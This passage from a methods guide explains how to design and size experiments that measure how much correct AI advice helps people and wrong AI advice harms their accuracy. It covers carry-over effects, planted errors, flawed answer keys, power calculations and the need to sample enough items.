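People who started with the AI kept making its mistakes almost as often after it was removed. Comparing the two groups over the first 40 samples gives a net harm of 30 points. Averaging over both halves, as researchers often do when everyone works both with and without AI, gives error rates of 37% with it and 20% without it. The apparent net harm is then only 17 points, because half of the supposedly unaided answers came from people who had already learned the AI's errors.

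People who began without the AI showed that they could classify these samples, but once they had it, they made as many errors as people who had used it from the start.

This AI made the same recognizable mistake every time, so participants could learn it as a rule. Errors with no obvious pattern would probably carry over less. The effect was also smaller in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, where people who had used the AI misjudged 18% of these samples after losing it and people who had never had it misjudged 5%. But researchers cannot know in advance how much will carry over, and separate groups avoid the problem. If the participants in *AI Knows Best?* picked up some of GPT-4's errors before they answered without it, the true net harm was larger than the 14 and 22 points calculated above.

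### Assigning people, not items

The same problem arises when researchers show everyone advice on a random selection of items. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician reviewed four cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. The remaining case supplied the unaided answer, but unless it came first, the clinician had already seen the AI's advice on at least one other patient.

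Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically that assigning advice item by item generally gives a biased estimate if earlier advice affects later decisions. In one of their models, people agree with an AI more readily as they get used to it. Suppose advice makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI the first time they see it, and 30 points more likely once they are used to seeing it on every item. If they see it on a random half of the items, they get only half as used to it, and the experiment measures an increase of about 20 points. For items that have two possible answers and that the AI gets wrong, the experiment would estimate a net harm of 20 points when the harm in regular use is 30. If people instead tire of alerts and start to ignore them, the experiment makes the advice look more influential than it would be in regular use.

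Wang and Baiocchi report that a test on data from the Dane County bail experiment found no sign that one hearing affected the next, although the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. When only one judge takes part, researchers cannot assign different participants to different arms. In most other experiments, they can assign each participant to one arm for the whole session.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate design for studying the carry-over itself. Some people always have the advice, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it shows whether using the AI has made them better or worse on their own. Vicente and Matute's second experiment made this kind of comparison and found 13 points more errors among people who had lost the advice. The staggered groups require many more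 participants, so a study that only needs to estimate B and H makes better use of a limited number by comparing people who always have the advice with people who never do.

### Keeping the rest of the experiment equal

Even after random assignment, researchers can treat the two groups differently. Time is the most common example. Si and colleagues set no limit, and people reading the Wikipedia passages were about as accurate as people reading GPT-3.5's explanations but spent two and a half times as long on each claim. Comparing only accuracy would miss that difference. With a limit of one minute per claim, the passages would probably have been less useful. Researchers can give both groups the same limit, as in the two Pakistani trials, or set no limit and report the time taken along with accuracy.

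A time limit on the whole session creates a different problem, because faster people complete more cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians had an hour for up to six cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first completed an average of 4.0 cases, and those who answered before seeing it completed 3.4. The researchers excluded 38 unfinished cases. If slower people are also more careful, or less able, counting every completed case equally gives the faster people too much weight. The arms are easier to compare if everyone has time to answer every item.

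Pay should not give one arm more reason to hurry than the other. Under a flat fee, people without AI may earn less per hour because their task takes longer, and they may start to guess. Si and colleagues paid everyone at least $14 an hour. Any bonus for right answers should also be the same in both arms.

Instructions are harder to equalize, because only participants in the aided arm need to know about the AI. Everett and colleagues encouraged clinicians to question the AI's conclusions and reminded them that it could be wrong. Such a warning might make people think more carefully about the whole case, so participants in an unaided arm should get an equally strong reminder to check their own reasoning. Both arms should also get the same training. In the Pakistani trial that had an arm without AI, both groups learned to use language models beforehand, so the training cannot explain the gap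 in their scores.

The two arms should also follow the same steps and have the same background information. In the charity experiment, people who received advice first stated how much they would like to give, then discussed it and made a final decision. People without advice decided only once. If stating a preference makes people reluctant to change it, this could hide part of the advice's effect. Asking the group without advice for two answers would have removed this difference in procedure. Vicente and Matute kept the arms more alike in their first experiment, where everyone saw the same tissue samples and the only addition was the AI's label.

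Researchers should run both arms at the same time, because participants' unaided skill and experience with AI can change between trials. Everett and colleagues compared their results with the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring system and found no significant benefit from an ordinary language model. Everett and colleagues attributed their better results to the way they had customized the AI. Clinicians with conventional resources scored almost the same in both trials, which supports the comparison. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial a year afterward, and this greater experience could explain some of the improvement.

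Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose 80 people in an unaided arm would get 65% of the items right and the other 20 would get 40% right, for an average of 60%. If those 20 find the task discouraging without AI and leave, the average rises to 65%. If everyone in the aided arm stays, and the five-point error is the same for both kinds of item, B comes out five points too low and H five points too high, which makes the AI look worse than it is on both measures.

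Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the instructions and practice items before random assignment, so that people who dislike the task leave before they are assigned to an arm. They should also report how many people left each arm and analyze everyone who finished as part of their assigned arm. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six clinicians did not follow the procedure, all of them in the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion. That group was not significantly slower than the other when everyone was included, but the difference became significant when the researchers excluded those six.

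Even then, the aided arm may differ for reasons unrelated to the content of the advice. People who expect a computer to catch their mistakes may look less carefully. A study's procedure can also make people look more carefully. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, to prove they had read its explanation, and this made them study the case again whether the AI was right or wrong.

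Whether to remove such effects depends on the purpose of the experiment. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system should leave them in, because a loss of attention is one consequence of buying it. A researcher studying the effect of the advice's content could have the unaided arm pick out important features too. To measure how much the mere presence of an AI changes people's work, researchers could withhold its advice on a few items, as in the sepsis experiment, and compare the answers with those of a separate group that never had the AI. Neither group would have a recommendation for those items, so any difference would come from lower effort, changed expectations or habits picked up from earlier advice.

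## Preparing the items and fixing the advice

To calculate net benefit and net harm, researchers sort everyone's answers by whether the AI was right on the item. They can look up what the AI advised people in the aided arm, but for the unaided arm they need to know what it would have advised. The simplest solution is to fix the advice before the experiment. The researchers give the AI every item, save its answers and grade them against the answer key. Everyone in the aided arm then sees the same saved answer to a given item, and the item's label, AI-correct or AI-wrong, applies to everyone in both arms.

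### When the advice depends on the person asking

A live chatbot can give people different answers to the same item, because its advice depends partly on what they type. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, had 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university work through 24 multiple-choice tasks on logic, data and the credibility of claims. Everyone gave a first answer and then a final one. In between, a third of the students got no help and the rest consulted ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4. Those with ChatGPT pasted in the task with a standard prompt and could then ask up to two follow-up questions. Half of them also had to answer three questions about their own reasoning before giving a final answer. Two coders read the conversations and recorded the last answer ChatGPT recommended in each. These answers were right 66.7% of the time.

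Final accuracy was 65.8% for students working alone and 72.4% for those with ChatGPT and no reflection questions. This 6.6-point gain comes from a randomized comparison. But students working alone had no conversations to code, so nobody can sort their answers into AI-correct and AI-wrong. The gain could reflect a net benefit of 10 points where the AI was correct and no net harm where it was wrong, or a net benefit of 25 points and a net harm of 30.

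Sorting only the aided arm's answers by whether the AI's advice was right, then comparing them with the unaided average, can make harmless advice look harmful, because students can change the advice they receive. Suppose ChatGPT's first reply to a task is wrong for everyone, and 50 of 100 students know the right answer and keep it whatever ChatGPT recommends. The advice changes nobody's answer. However, 30 of those 50 object to the reply, and ChatGPT then endorses the right answer. Coders would count 30 conversations as right and 70 as wrong. Only 20 of the 70 students whose conversations ended with a wrong recommendation answer correctly, or 29%, compared with 50% in the unaided arm. The advice seems to have lowered accuracy by 21 points, but the gap arises because 30 students who knew the answer moved themselves out of the AI-wrong group. In Ren's study, conversations averaged 2.34 turns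 out of a possible three, so at least two thirds of them went beyond the first reply.

Ren's main comparison largely avoids this problem. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations without the reflection questions and 39.7% with them. The questions came after each conversation, so they could affect ChatGPT's advice only through what students had learned to expect from earlier tasks. But the 62.4% includes cases where students would have chosen the same wrong answer without the advice.

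Some of the published figures also conflict. Ren reports that students without the reflection questions ended up agreeing with ChatGPT on 59% of tasks. If they accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers, they accepted only about 57% of its right ones, and their overall accuracy was at most 51%. But the reported accuracy is 72.4%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the study's design is more useful than its numbers.

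### Keeping a live conversation and a usable label

One could still use Ren's records to label the tasks for every group. Each task went to ChatGPT with the same prompt in a fresh conversation, so its first reply came before the student could argue with it. With 228 students using ChatGPT, there should be 228 first replies to each task. One could label a task AI-wrong if, say, at least 80% of those replies were wrong, and use the same label for the students who worked alone. In a new study, researchers can send the standard prompt to the model 20 or 30 times for each item before recruiting anyone, and put items with mixed replies in a separate category. Comparing the arms then shows how using a chatbot changes accuracy on items it usually gets wrong at first, including any improvement people get by questioning it.

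Researchers can also fix the chatbot's position but let it generate its own wording during the conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for a preselected answer, and Shaw and Nave's hidden instructions worked similarly. Such instructions don't guarantee that the chatbot performs consistently, and Jones and colleagues note that some wrong answers were hard to defend coherently. Researchers should still sort people's answers by the position they assigned to the chatbot. Relabelling the conversations in which it abandoned that position would bring back the original problem, because knowledgeable people are more likely to make it do so.

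Fixed advice avoids these difficulties, but Jones and colleagues found that a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer was substantially less persuasive than a live conversation. An experiment with saved text may therefore underestimate both B and H for a chatbot that people normally talk to. This problem does not arise for software that shows every user the same output, such as a program that marks X-rays.

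### Real errors and planted errors

To predict a particular system's effect, researchers should use the errors it really makes. These tend to fall on items that people also find hard, as with the cancers that both the mammography software and unaided readers missed. The unaided arm accounts for this because it judges the same items. But it can be hard to tell whether H is small because people resisted the wrong advice or because they had few right answers to lose. Real errors are also scarce when the AI is good. If it is right 97% of the time, researchers have to grade about 1,000 items to collect 30 errors.

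Planting errors in the advice solves both problems. The researchers prepare right and wrong advice for every item and randomly choose which version each person in the aided arm sees. Each item then appears with no advice, with right advice and with wrong advice, so the same unaided accuracy is the baseline for both B and H, and differences in item difficulty cannot distort the comparison between B and H.

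This advantage depends on random rotation. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. They planted errors by reversing the AI's recommendation on 6 of the 24 X-rays, the same six for everyone. Any difference in people's behaviour under right and wrong advice could therefore have come from the X-rays, so they had to adjust for difficulty statistically. If they had reversed a different random six for each person, the design itself would have accounted for difficulty.

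Planted errors may be unlike real ones. A reversed recommendation can be absurd on an item that no working system would get wrong, and experts may reject it more easily than a real mistake. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), wrong suggestions about eardrum images lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians. The AI was fictitious, so this is limited evidence that such physicians would catch a real system's errors. A good compromise is to ask the real model each question many times and save one right and one wrong answer wherever it gives both.

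*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* used planted errors in all three of its experiments, which had 1,372 participants in total. The benefit of 25 points and the harm of 14 calculated earlier come from Study 1 (the abstract gives 15 for the harm). Study 3 tested whether paying people for right answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right would help them resist wrong advice. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which was placed at random in the sequence and used to measure unaided accuracy.

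| Group in Study 3 | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for right answers or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| Payment for right answers and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 | 18.7 |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced uncritical use of the chatbot, since people who consulted it rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without payment and feedback. But net harm did not fall. With payment and feedback, people tried harder and also did much better on the puzzle without the chatbot, so they had more right answers to lose. Wrong advice reduced the number of right answers by 28% in one group and 29% in the other. The unaided figures come from one puzzle per person, so the apparent rise in H may be due to chance. Even so, a higher rejection rate alone does not show that people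 are better protected from the AI's mistakes.

### When unaided people are only guessing

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training to receive no explanations, correct AI-generated explanations or misleading ones. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The misleading explanations often drew a wrong conclusion from accurate premises. In a news report on the trial, *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026), Solan gives accuracies of 21% with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. B is therefore 2 points and H is 12.

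Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading AI explanations harmed these students more than correct ones helped them. However, if the questions had five options, guessing alone would get 20% right, so most of the right answers in the group without explanations were probably lucky guesses. In that case, the misleading explanations mainly steered guessers towards a particular wrong option, and the result is little evidence of whether students would abandon something they knew. H also can't exceed 21 points, because scores can't fall below zero. Students who knew more would have more right answers to lose but would also be better at spotting the errors, so their net harm could be larger or smaller.

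The small net benefit is harder to understand, because accuracy had room to rise by 79 points. According to Solan, 70% of the wrong answers in the misleading group were the option that the explanation promoted, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Misleading explanations therefore raised the share of all answers choosing the promoted option from about 20% to 64%, while correct explanations raised the share choosing the right option from 21% to only 23%. Students who are guessing can hardly tell a good explanation from a bad one, so we would expect them to follow both kinds about equally. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an answer. Unless that can be ruled out, the trial is weak evidence that wrong advice generally influences people more than right advice.

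The trial also shows that results depend heavily on which errors researchers plant. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students with misleading explanations chose the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of students without explanations. On less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%. Researchers could make H larger or smaller by writing more or less convincing errors, so they should decide how to write the errors before seeing any results, and publish the full text of them.

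A pilot test without advice would show whether people score near chance while there is still time to change the questions. Jones and colleagues tested their 30 two-option questions on 90 students, who got 47% right, no better than guessing. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that people found difficult. Such questions suit a study of persuasion, but to measure how often wrong advice makes people miss questions they would otherwise get right, an experiment needs questions that people can often answer unaided. An experiment meant to predict the effect of a real system should keep the mix of easy and hard questions that its users will face.

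### How often the advice should be wrong

Including more AI-wrong items lets an experiment estimate H more precisely, but frequent errors may also teach people to distrust the AI. Han and colleagues used 18 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones because they feared that, with equal numbers, participants would treat the advice as unreliable from the start. They also put two errors in each block of eight X-rays and did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

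Jones and colleagues tested how an AI's record affects how often it persuades people. Participants had five conversations with an assistant that was right in all, half or none of the first four, and learned the correct answer after each. When the assistant disagreed with them, the always-right assistant persuaded people 80% of the time at first and 95% by the fourth conversation. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the assistant that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, people did not adjust in this way, and a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one.

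The share of wrong advice is therefore most likely to distort B and H when participants can find out whether the advice was right. Removing feedback reduces this risk, but if users of the real system soon learn of its mistakes, participants should learn of them too. What researchers tell people about the AI also matters. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) told some students that an AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and others nothing. It found that the warning about errors reduced how much students picked up the AI's bias.

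If B and H don't depend much on the share of wrong advice, researchers can include extra AI-wrong items and correct for them afterwards by calculating the overall effect, qB − (1 − q)H, with q set to the accuracy they expect in use. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, the chatbot was right about half the time, and the formula gives a gain of 5.5 points. With the same B and H, a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would give a gain of 23 points. To test the assumption about B and H, researchers can randomly assign some of the aided arm to see more wrong advice than the rest, and compare B and H between the two groups.

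This correction is straightforward for real errors if the AI-correct and AI-wrong items in the experiment are random samples of each kind. Planted errors need more care, because they fall equally on easy and hard items while real errors do not. Suppose that half of the items are easy and half are hard, with these results:

| Items | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | B | H | Real AI's accuracy |
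|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 50% | 10 | 30 | 98% |
| Hard | 40% | 80% | 20% | 40 | 20 | 62% |

On average, B and H are each 25 points and the AI's accuracy is 80%, which gives an overall effect of 15 points. But the real AI would rarely be wrong on easy items. Applying the formula separately gives gains of 9.2 points on easy items and 17.2 on hard ones, an average of 13.2. In general, researchers should estimate how often the real AI is right on each item, or at least on each kind of item, and apply the formula at that level before averaging.

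### When people choose whether to ask

In many experiments, people in the aided arm can ignore the AI. Participants in Shaw and Nave's Study 1 consulted the chatbot on 54.4% of the puzzles where it would be right and 52.8% of those where it would be wrong. The net benefit of 25.2 points and the net harm of 14.3 points therefore measure the effect of access to a chatbot, which is what a school needs to know when deciding whether to allow one. The effect of consulting the chatbot is larger, because these averages include the attempts, about half of the total, in which participants didn't consult it.

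Dividing each figure by the share of attempts in which people consulted the chatbot gives a benefit of 46 points per consultation when the chatbot was right (25.2/0.544) and a harm of 27 points when it was wrong (14.3/0.528). These estimates assume that having the chatbot available affects an answer only if the person consults it on that puzzle, which statisticians call an exclusion restriction. This assumption would fail if people worked less carefully because they knew help was available, or if an earlier consultation affected their later answers. If availability alone lowered performance by 5 points on puzzles people did without consulting the chatbot, the benefit of a consultation would be 51 points and the harm 23.

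The published figures allow a partial check of the assumption. When the chatbot was right, people who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time, so consultations account for about 50 of the 71 right answers per hundred attempts. The other 21 came from the 46 attempts in which people did not consult it, an accuracy of about 45%, compared with 45.8% in the unaided arm. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, people who used the chatbot at most once also did about as well as participants on a puzzle without it. These results are compatible with the assumption but do not prove it. If people skipped the chatbot mainly on puzzles they found easy, they should have scored above the unaided average, and 45% would suggest that having it available had made them less careful.

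The estimates also apply only to occasions when people chose to ask. Requiring everyone to consult the chatbot might have a different effect, because those who avoided it in the experiment may be more sceptical. Researchers also can't simply compare answers given with and without a consultation inside the aided arm, since people who ask may know less about the question. With fixed advice, researchers can easily record these choices by putting the saved answer behind a button, but they should analyse everyone in the aided arm, including people who never press it.

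### Partly correct advice and doubtful answer keys

Some advice, such as a list of possible diagnoses, is not simply right or wrong. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* describes a 2021 trial with an AI much weaker than today's. In the trial, 22 physicians diagnosed 16 written cases, and half of the physicians also saw the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Physicians could give up to three diagnoses per case and got credit if one was correct. A further analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, counted the AI as correct in the eight cases where the right diagnosis was anywhere on its list.

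Under that rule, a list with nine wrong diagnoses above the right one counts as correct advice, although it may mislead more than it helps. Since physicians could give three diagnoses, it would be more consistent to count the advice as correct only if the right diagnosis was among the AI's first three. Researchers can also treat partly correct advice as a third category and measure its accuracy separately in each arm. The overall effect is then the average change in accuracy across the categories, weighted by how common each one is. Researchers should choose the rule before collecting answers, so that they cannot pick the one that gives the most striking result.

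Errors in the answer key can make a benefit of AI advice count as harm. If the label on a yes-or-no item is wrong, correct advice counts as wrong, and people who follow it seem to make an error. Han and colleagues defined a correct recommendation as one that matched the label in a public collection of X-rays, and they caution that this label is not an independent clinical diagnosis.

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 such items and the key is wrong on 5% of them, regardless of whether the AI is right. The key correctly identifies 95 of the AI's 100 real errors, but it also marks 45 of the AI's right answers as wrong. The AI was therefore right on almost a third of the 140 items labelled AI-wrong. If the true B is 10 points and the true H is 30, the measured H is only about 24. The problem grows as AI improves. If the AI is right on 990 items and the key is still wrong on 5%, about five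 out of six of the AI's apparent errors are errors in the key.

A good AI makes few apparent errors, so experts can usually recheck all of them before the experiment. They should not know which answer is the AI's and which is the key's. They should also recheck a sample of the items labelled AI-correct, because the AI's answer and the key may both be wrong. Where the experts still disagree, researchers can calculate B and H with and without the disputed items. Dropping those items altogether would leave only clear-cut cases, but people may need advice most on cases that divide experts.

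## How many people and items are needed

When an AI is usually right, people have many chances to benefit from its advice and few chances to be misled by it. If someone judges 20 items and the AI is right on 78% of them, they get correct advice on about 16 items and wrong advice on only four or five. An experiment can therefore be large enough to measure B well but much too small to measure H. Researchers who want to measure both need to recruit as many people as H requires.

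### Calculating the number of people

An answer is either right or wrong, so if its chance of being right is p, its variance is p(1 − p). Suppose each person judges m0 AI-wrong items. If a person's answers were uncorrelated, their average would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m0. But some people know more than others, or are more inclined to believe a computer, so a person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. Each answer has a correlation of ρ with each of the m0 − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m0 − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the same formula for experiments that assign whole seminar groups, with students in place of answers.

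Averaging over the n people in an arm divides the variance by n. The two arms contain different people, so their variances add up. The standard error of H, which is the typical size of its chance error, is therefore the square root of

[h0(1 − h0) + a0(1 − a0)] × [1 + (m0 − 1)ρ] / (n × m0).

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the effect is as large as they assume. An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80% of estimates fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value, so the true H has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives

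people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h0(1 − h0) + a0(1 − a0)] × [1 + (m0 − 1)ρ] / (m0H²).

Suppose researchers want to repeat the GPT-3.5 study by Si and colleagues, in which accuracy on AI-wrong claims was 49% without the explanation and 35% with it. Each person judges 20 claims, and the AI is wrong on 22% of them, so m0 is 4.4. If ρ is 0.1, the researchers need 59 people per arm to detect the harm. On the other 15.6 claims, which the AI gets right, accuracy was 61% without the explanation and 87% with it, so the same formula gives 7 people per arm to detect the benefit.

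Seven people per arm is too few for an experiment, because the formula relies on approximations that fail in small groups. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends simulation or additional clusters in such cases, and also when the outcome is very rare or very common. The contrast between 7 and 59 is still real. Wrong advice was scarce, which accounts for a factor of about 1.9. The harm was also smaller than the benefit, which accounts for a factor of 3.4, since halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The rest arises because answers varied more on claims the AI got wrong, where accuracy was closer to 50%.

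As AI improves, scarcity matters more. The table keeps the harm at 14 points and ρ at 0.1.

| Design | AI-wrong items per person | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, AI right on 78% | 4.4 | 59 |
| 20 items, AI right on 95% | 1 | 191 |
| 100 items, AI right on 95% | 5 | 54 |
| 20 items, AI right on 50% | 10 | 37 |

If the AI is 95% accurate and each person sees 20 items, researchers should give everyone exactly one item that the AI gets wrong. If they drew the items at random, about 36% of people would get none and contribute nothing to the estimate of H, while others would get two or three.

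Having each person judge more items helps only up to a point, because the experiment still needs enough people to average out the differences between them. With ρ at 0.1, detecting a harm of 14 points takes at least 20 people per arm, even if each person judges thousands of AI-wrong items.

ρ is often a guess. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* allowed for correlations from 0.1 to 0.4 in setting a target of 250 clinicians. The first design in the table needs 44 people per arm if ρ is zero, 59 if it is 0.1, and 103 if it is 0.4. The correlation matters more when each person judges many AI-wrong items. With ten each, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the requirement from 37 people per arm to 88.

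If the only aim is to estimate the overall effect, H doesn't have to be measured as precisely. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, a 10-point error in H changes the estimate by only half a point. Precision in H matters more when researchers want to know how well people catch the AI's mistakes, or when those mistakes are especially harmful.

### The cost of adding AI errors

Choosing items so that the AI gives wrong advice on half of them reduces the number of people needed per arm from 59 to 37, but people may trust an AI less when it is wrong that often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after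 one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

Going from three errors to five therefore lowered bids by about an eighth. If more frequent errors reduced H in the same proportion, from 14 points to about 12, researchers would need 48 people per arm instead of 37. Their estimate would also be too low for the real system, whose users would still lose 14 points. This is only a rough guide to how much H might change, because bidding for a tool is not the same as following its advice.

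Anthis and colleagues showed everyone whether each diagram was right. Judging by Jones and colleagues' experiments, withholding this feedback should preserve most of the statistical gain, although people can recognize some errors without being told.

Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who plant errors on items that a real AI would get right.

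### How precise the GPT-3.5 study was

Si and colleagues had 16 people in each arm, about a quarter of the 59 that the formula requires. They reported a standard deviation across people of 24 percentage points for unaided accuracy on AI-wrong claims and 22 points for aided accuracy. The standard error of H is therefore

√(0.24²/16 + 0.22²/16) = 0.081,

or about 8 points. For two groups of 16, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.04 standard errors either side of the estimate. The harm of 14 points therefore has an interval from −3 to 31 points, which includes no harm at all and a harm more than twice the estimate.

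Si and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop in accuracy as significant. They give no test result for this comparison, but the p-values they report for other comparisons match one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. A one-sided test of the drop gives a p-value of about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and a two-sided test gives about 0.096. A two-sided test is more appropriate because they list no hypothesis that accuracy on these claims would be lower with explanations than with no help. They also mention a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when researchers test several differences. With just two comparisons, the threshold would be 0.025, and the drop would not be significant even in a one-sided test.

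The result is therefore suggestive evidence of harm. The evidence of benefit is much stronger, because the same calculation for AI-correct claims gives a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from about 17 to 35 points.

The standard deviations also provide a check on ρ. If each person's answers were independent, the standard deviations on the AI-wrong claims would be about 24 and 23 points, almost exactly what Si and colleagues found. On the AI-correct claims, the aided group's standard deviation was 13 points, compared with about 8.5 if answers were independent, which implies a ρ of about 0.09. Sixteen people are too few to estimate a correlation well, but these figures give no reason to think 0.1 is too low for this task.

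If the true harm is 14 points, an experiment of this size has only about a 40% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test. An estimate would have to reach about 17 points to be significant, so every significant estimate would exaggerate the harm, and these estimates would average about 22 points. The exaggeration grows as power falls. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, simulates a study with 10% power, in which the significant estimates average more than three times the true effect.

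### Why more people cannot replace more items

The formula so far covers only the AI-wrong items in the experiment, but researchers usually want to know what would happen with other items of the same kind. Wrong advice ranges from absurd to persuasive, so H differs from item to item. If an experiment happens to include unusually persuasive errors, recruiting more people will only produce a more precise estimate of H for those errors.

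Suppose H varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even with unlimited people, the average of H over k AI-wrong items would have a standard error of 20/√k points. To detect a harm of 14 points with 80% power, the standard error can be at most 14/2.8, or 5 points, so the experiment needs at least (20/5)², or 16, AI-wrong items. A more exact calculation, which allows for estimating this standard deviation from so few items, gives 18 or 19.

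The assumed standard deviation of 20 points is not extreme. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations raised the share of medical students choosing the promoted answer by 64 points on the most persuasive questions and by 19 points on others. If the two sets of questions were equally large, this difference alone would give a standard deviation of more than 22 points.

When the number of people is limited, chance error from both people and items matters. The table shows how many people each arm needs if each person judges 4.4 items that the AI got wrong, out of a larger set, and ρ is 0.1.

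| Different AI-wrong items in the whole experiment | People per arm |
|---|---|
| So many that their number hardly matters | 59 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 44, as in the GPT-3.5 study | 92 |
| 20 | 291 |
| 16 | No number is enough |

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that this limit is general. When everyone responds to the same sample of items, adding people raises power towards a maximum that depends on the items and may be far below 100%. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) notes that many researchers expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power. It cites one field of psychology in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

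Si and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving each person a different random 20 of their 200 claims. If everyone had judged the same 20, and the AI had been wrong about four or five of them, power to detect a 14-point harm could not have exceeded about 30% however many people took part, though each person would have done the same amount of work. Judd and colleagues recommend spreading people over different items whenever each answer takes a lot of effort. In one of their examples, 30 people give 15 answers each. They could all judge the same 15 items, or each judge a different 15, which would take 450 items. If researchers can't find that many, they could split the people into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 items, 45 in all.

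If people and items vary about equally, Judd and colleagues also advise adding to whichever sample is smaller. For example, with 300 people and 10 items, adding ten items usually helps much more than adding ten people.

People in both arms judge the same items, so an item's difficulty cancels out of H, leaving only the variation in how much the advice changes answers. If each arm had its own items, differences in difficulty would add to the chance error.

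A small set of items is sometimes enough. If a company wants to know how people respond to the 12 errors that its software is known to make, it needs only those 12 items, though its conclusion won't extend to other errors. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that someone repeating an experiment should use new items as well as new people, and often more items than the original. With the same items, a result that depends on a few peculiar ones may appear again and be mistaken for confirmation.

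### Comparing two ways of presenting advice

Researchers often want to know whether a new interface reduces H. Suppose the GPT-3.5 explanations cause a harm of 14 points and a redesigned version would halve it, so that accuracy on AI-wrong claims is 35% with the old version and 42% with the new one. If both versions share an unaided arm, its accuracy cancels out:

(h0 − 35%) − (h0 − 42%) = 7 points.

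The researchers can therefore compare the two aided arms directly. For accuracies of 35% and 42%, a difference of 7 points, the formula gives 230 people per arm, about four times as many as for detecting the original harm. If the new interface reduces the harm by only 4 points, they need 695 per arm. These figures leave out variation between items, so the researchers will need more people if the new interface helps more with some errors than with others.

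Comparing the harm to two groups of people is harder still, because each group needs its own unaided arm. Suppose beginners lose 14 points and experts lose 7, and for simplicity both are 49% accurate without AI. Detecting the difference takes 474 people in each of four arms, or 1,896 in all, which is 16 times the 118 needed to detect a 14-point harm in one group. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* reaches the same multiple for a difference between two effects that is half as large as their average. If the difference is as large as the average effect, the multiple is only four. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that detecting a change that removes 70% of an effect takes four times as many people in each arm and twice as many arms, so a study that needed 100 people would need 800.

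If k aided arms share one unaided arm and the main aim is to compare each of them with it, the most efficient design makes the unaided arm √k times as large as each aided arm. With four interfaces and 300 people, that means 100 people without AI and 50 with each interface. Compared with five equal arms of 60, this reduces the variance of each estimate of H by 10%. But it increases the variance of comparisons between interfaces by 20%, so equal arms are better if the main question is which interface works best.

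When several interfaces are compared with the same unaided group, chance error in that group affects every comparison. If its members happen to score five points too high on the items the AI gets wrong, every interface seems to cause five points too much harm. Similar estimates of H from one experiment are therefore weaker confirmation of each other than they look.

### Checking the plan by simulation

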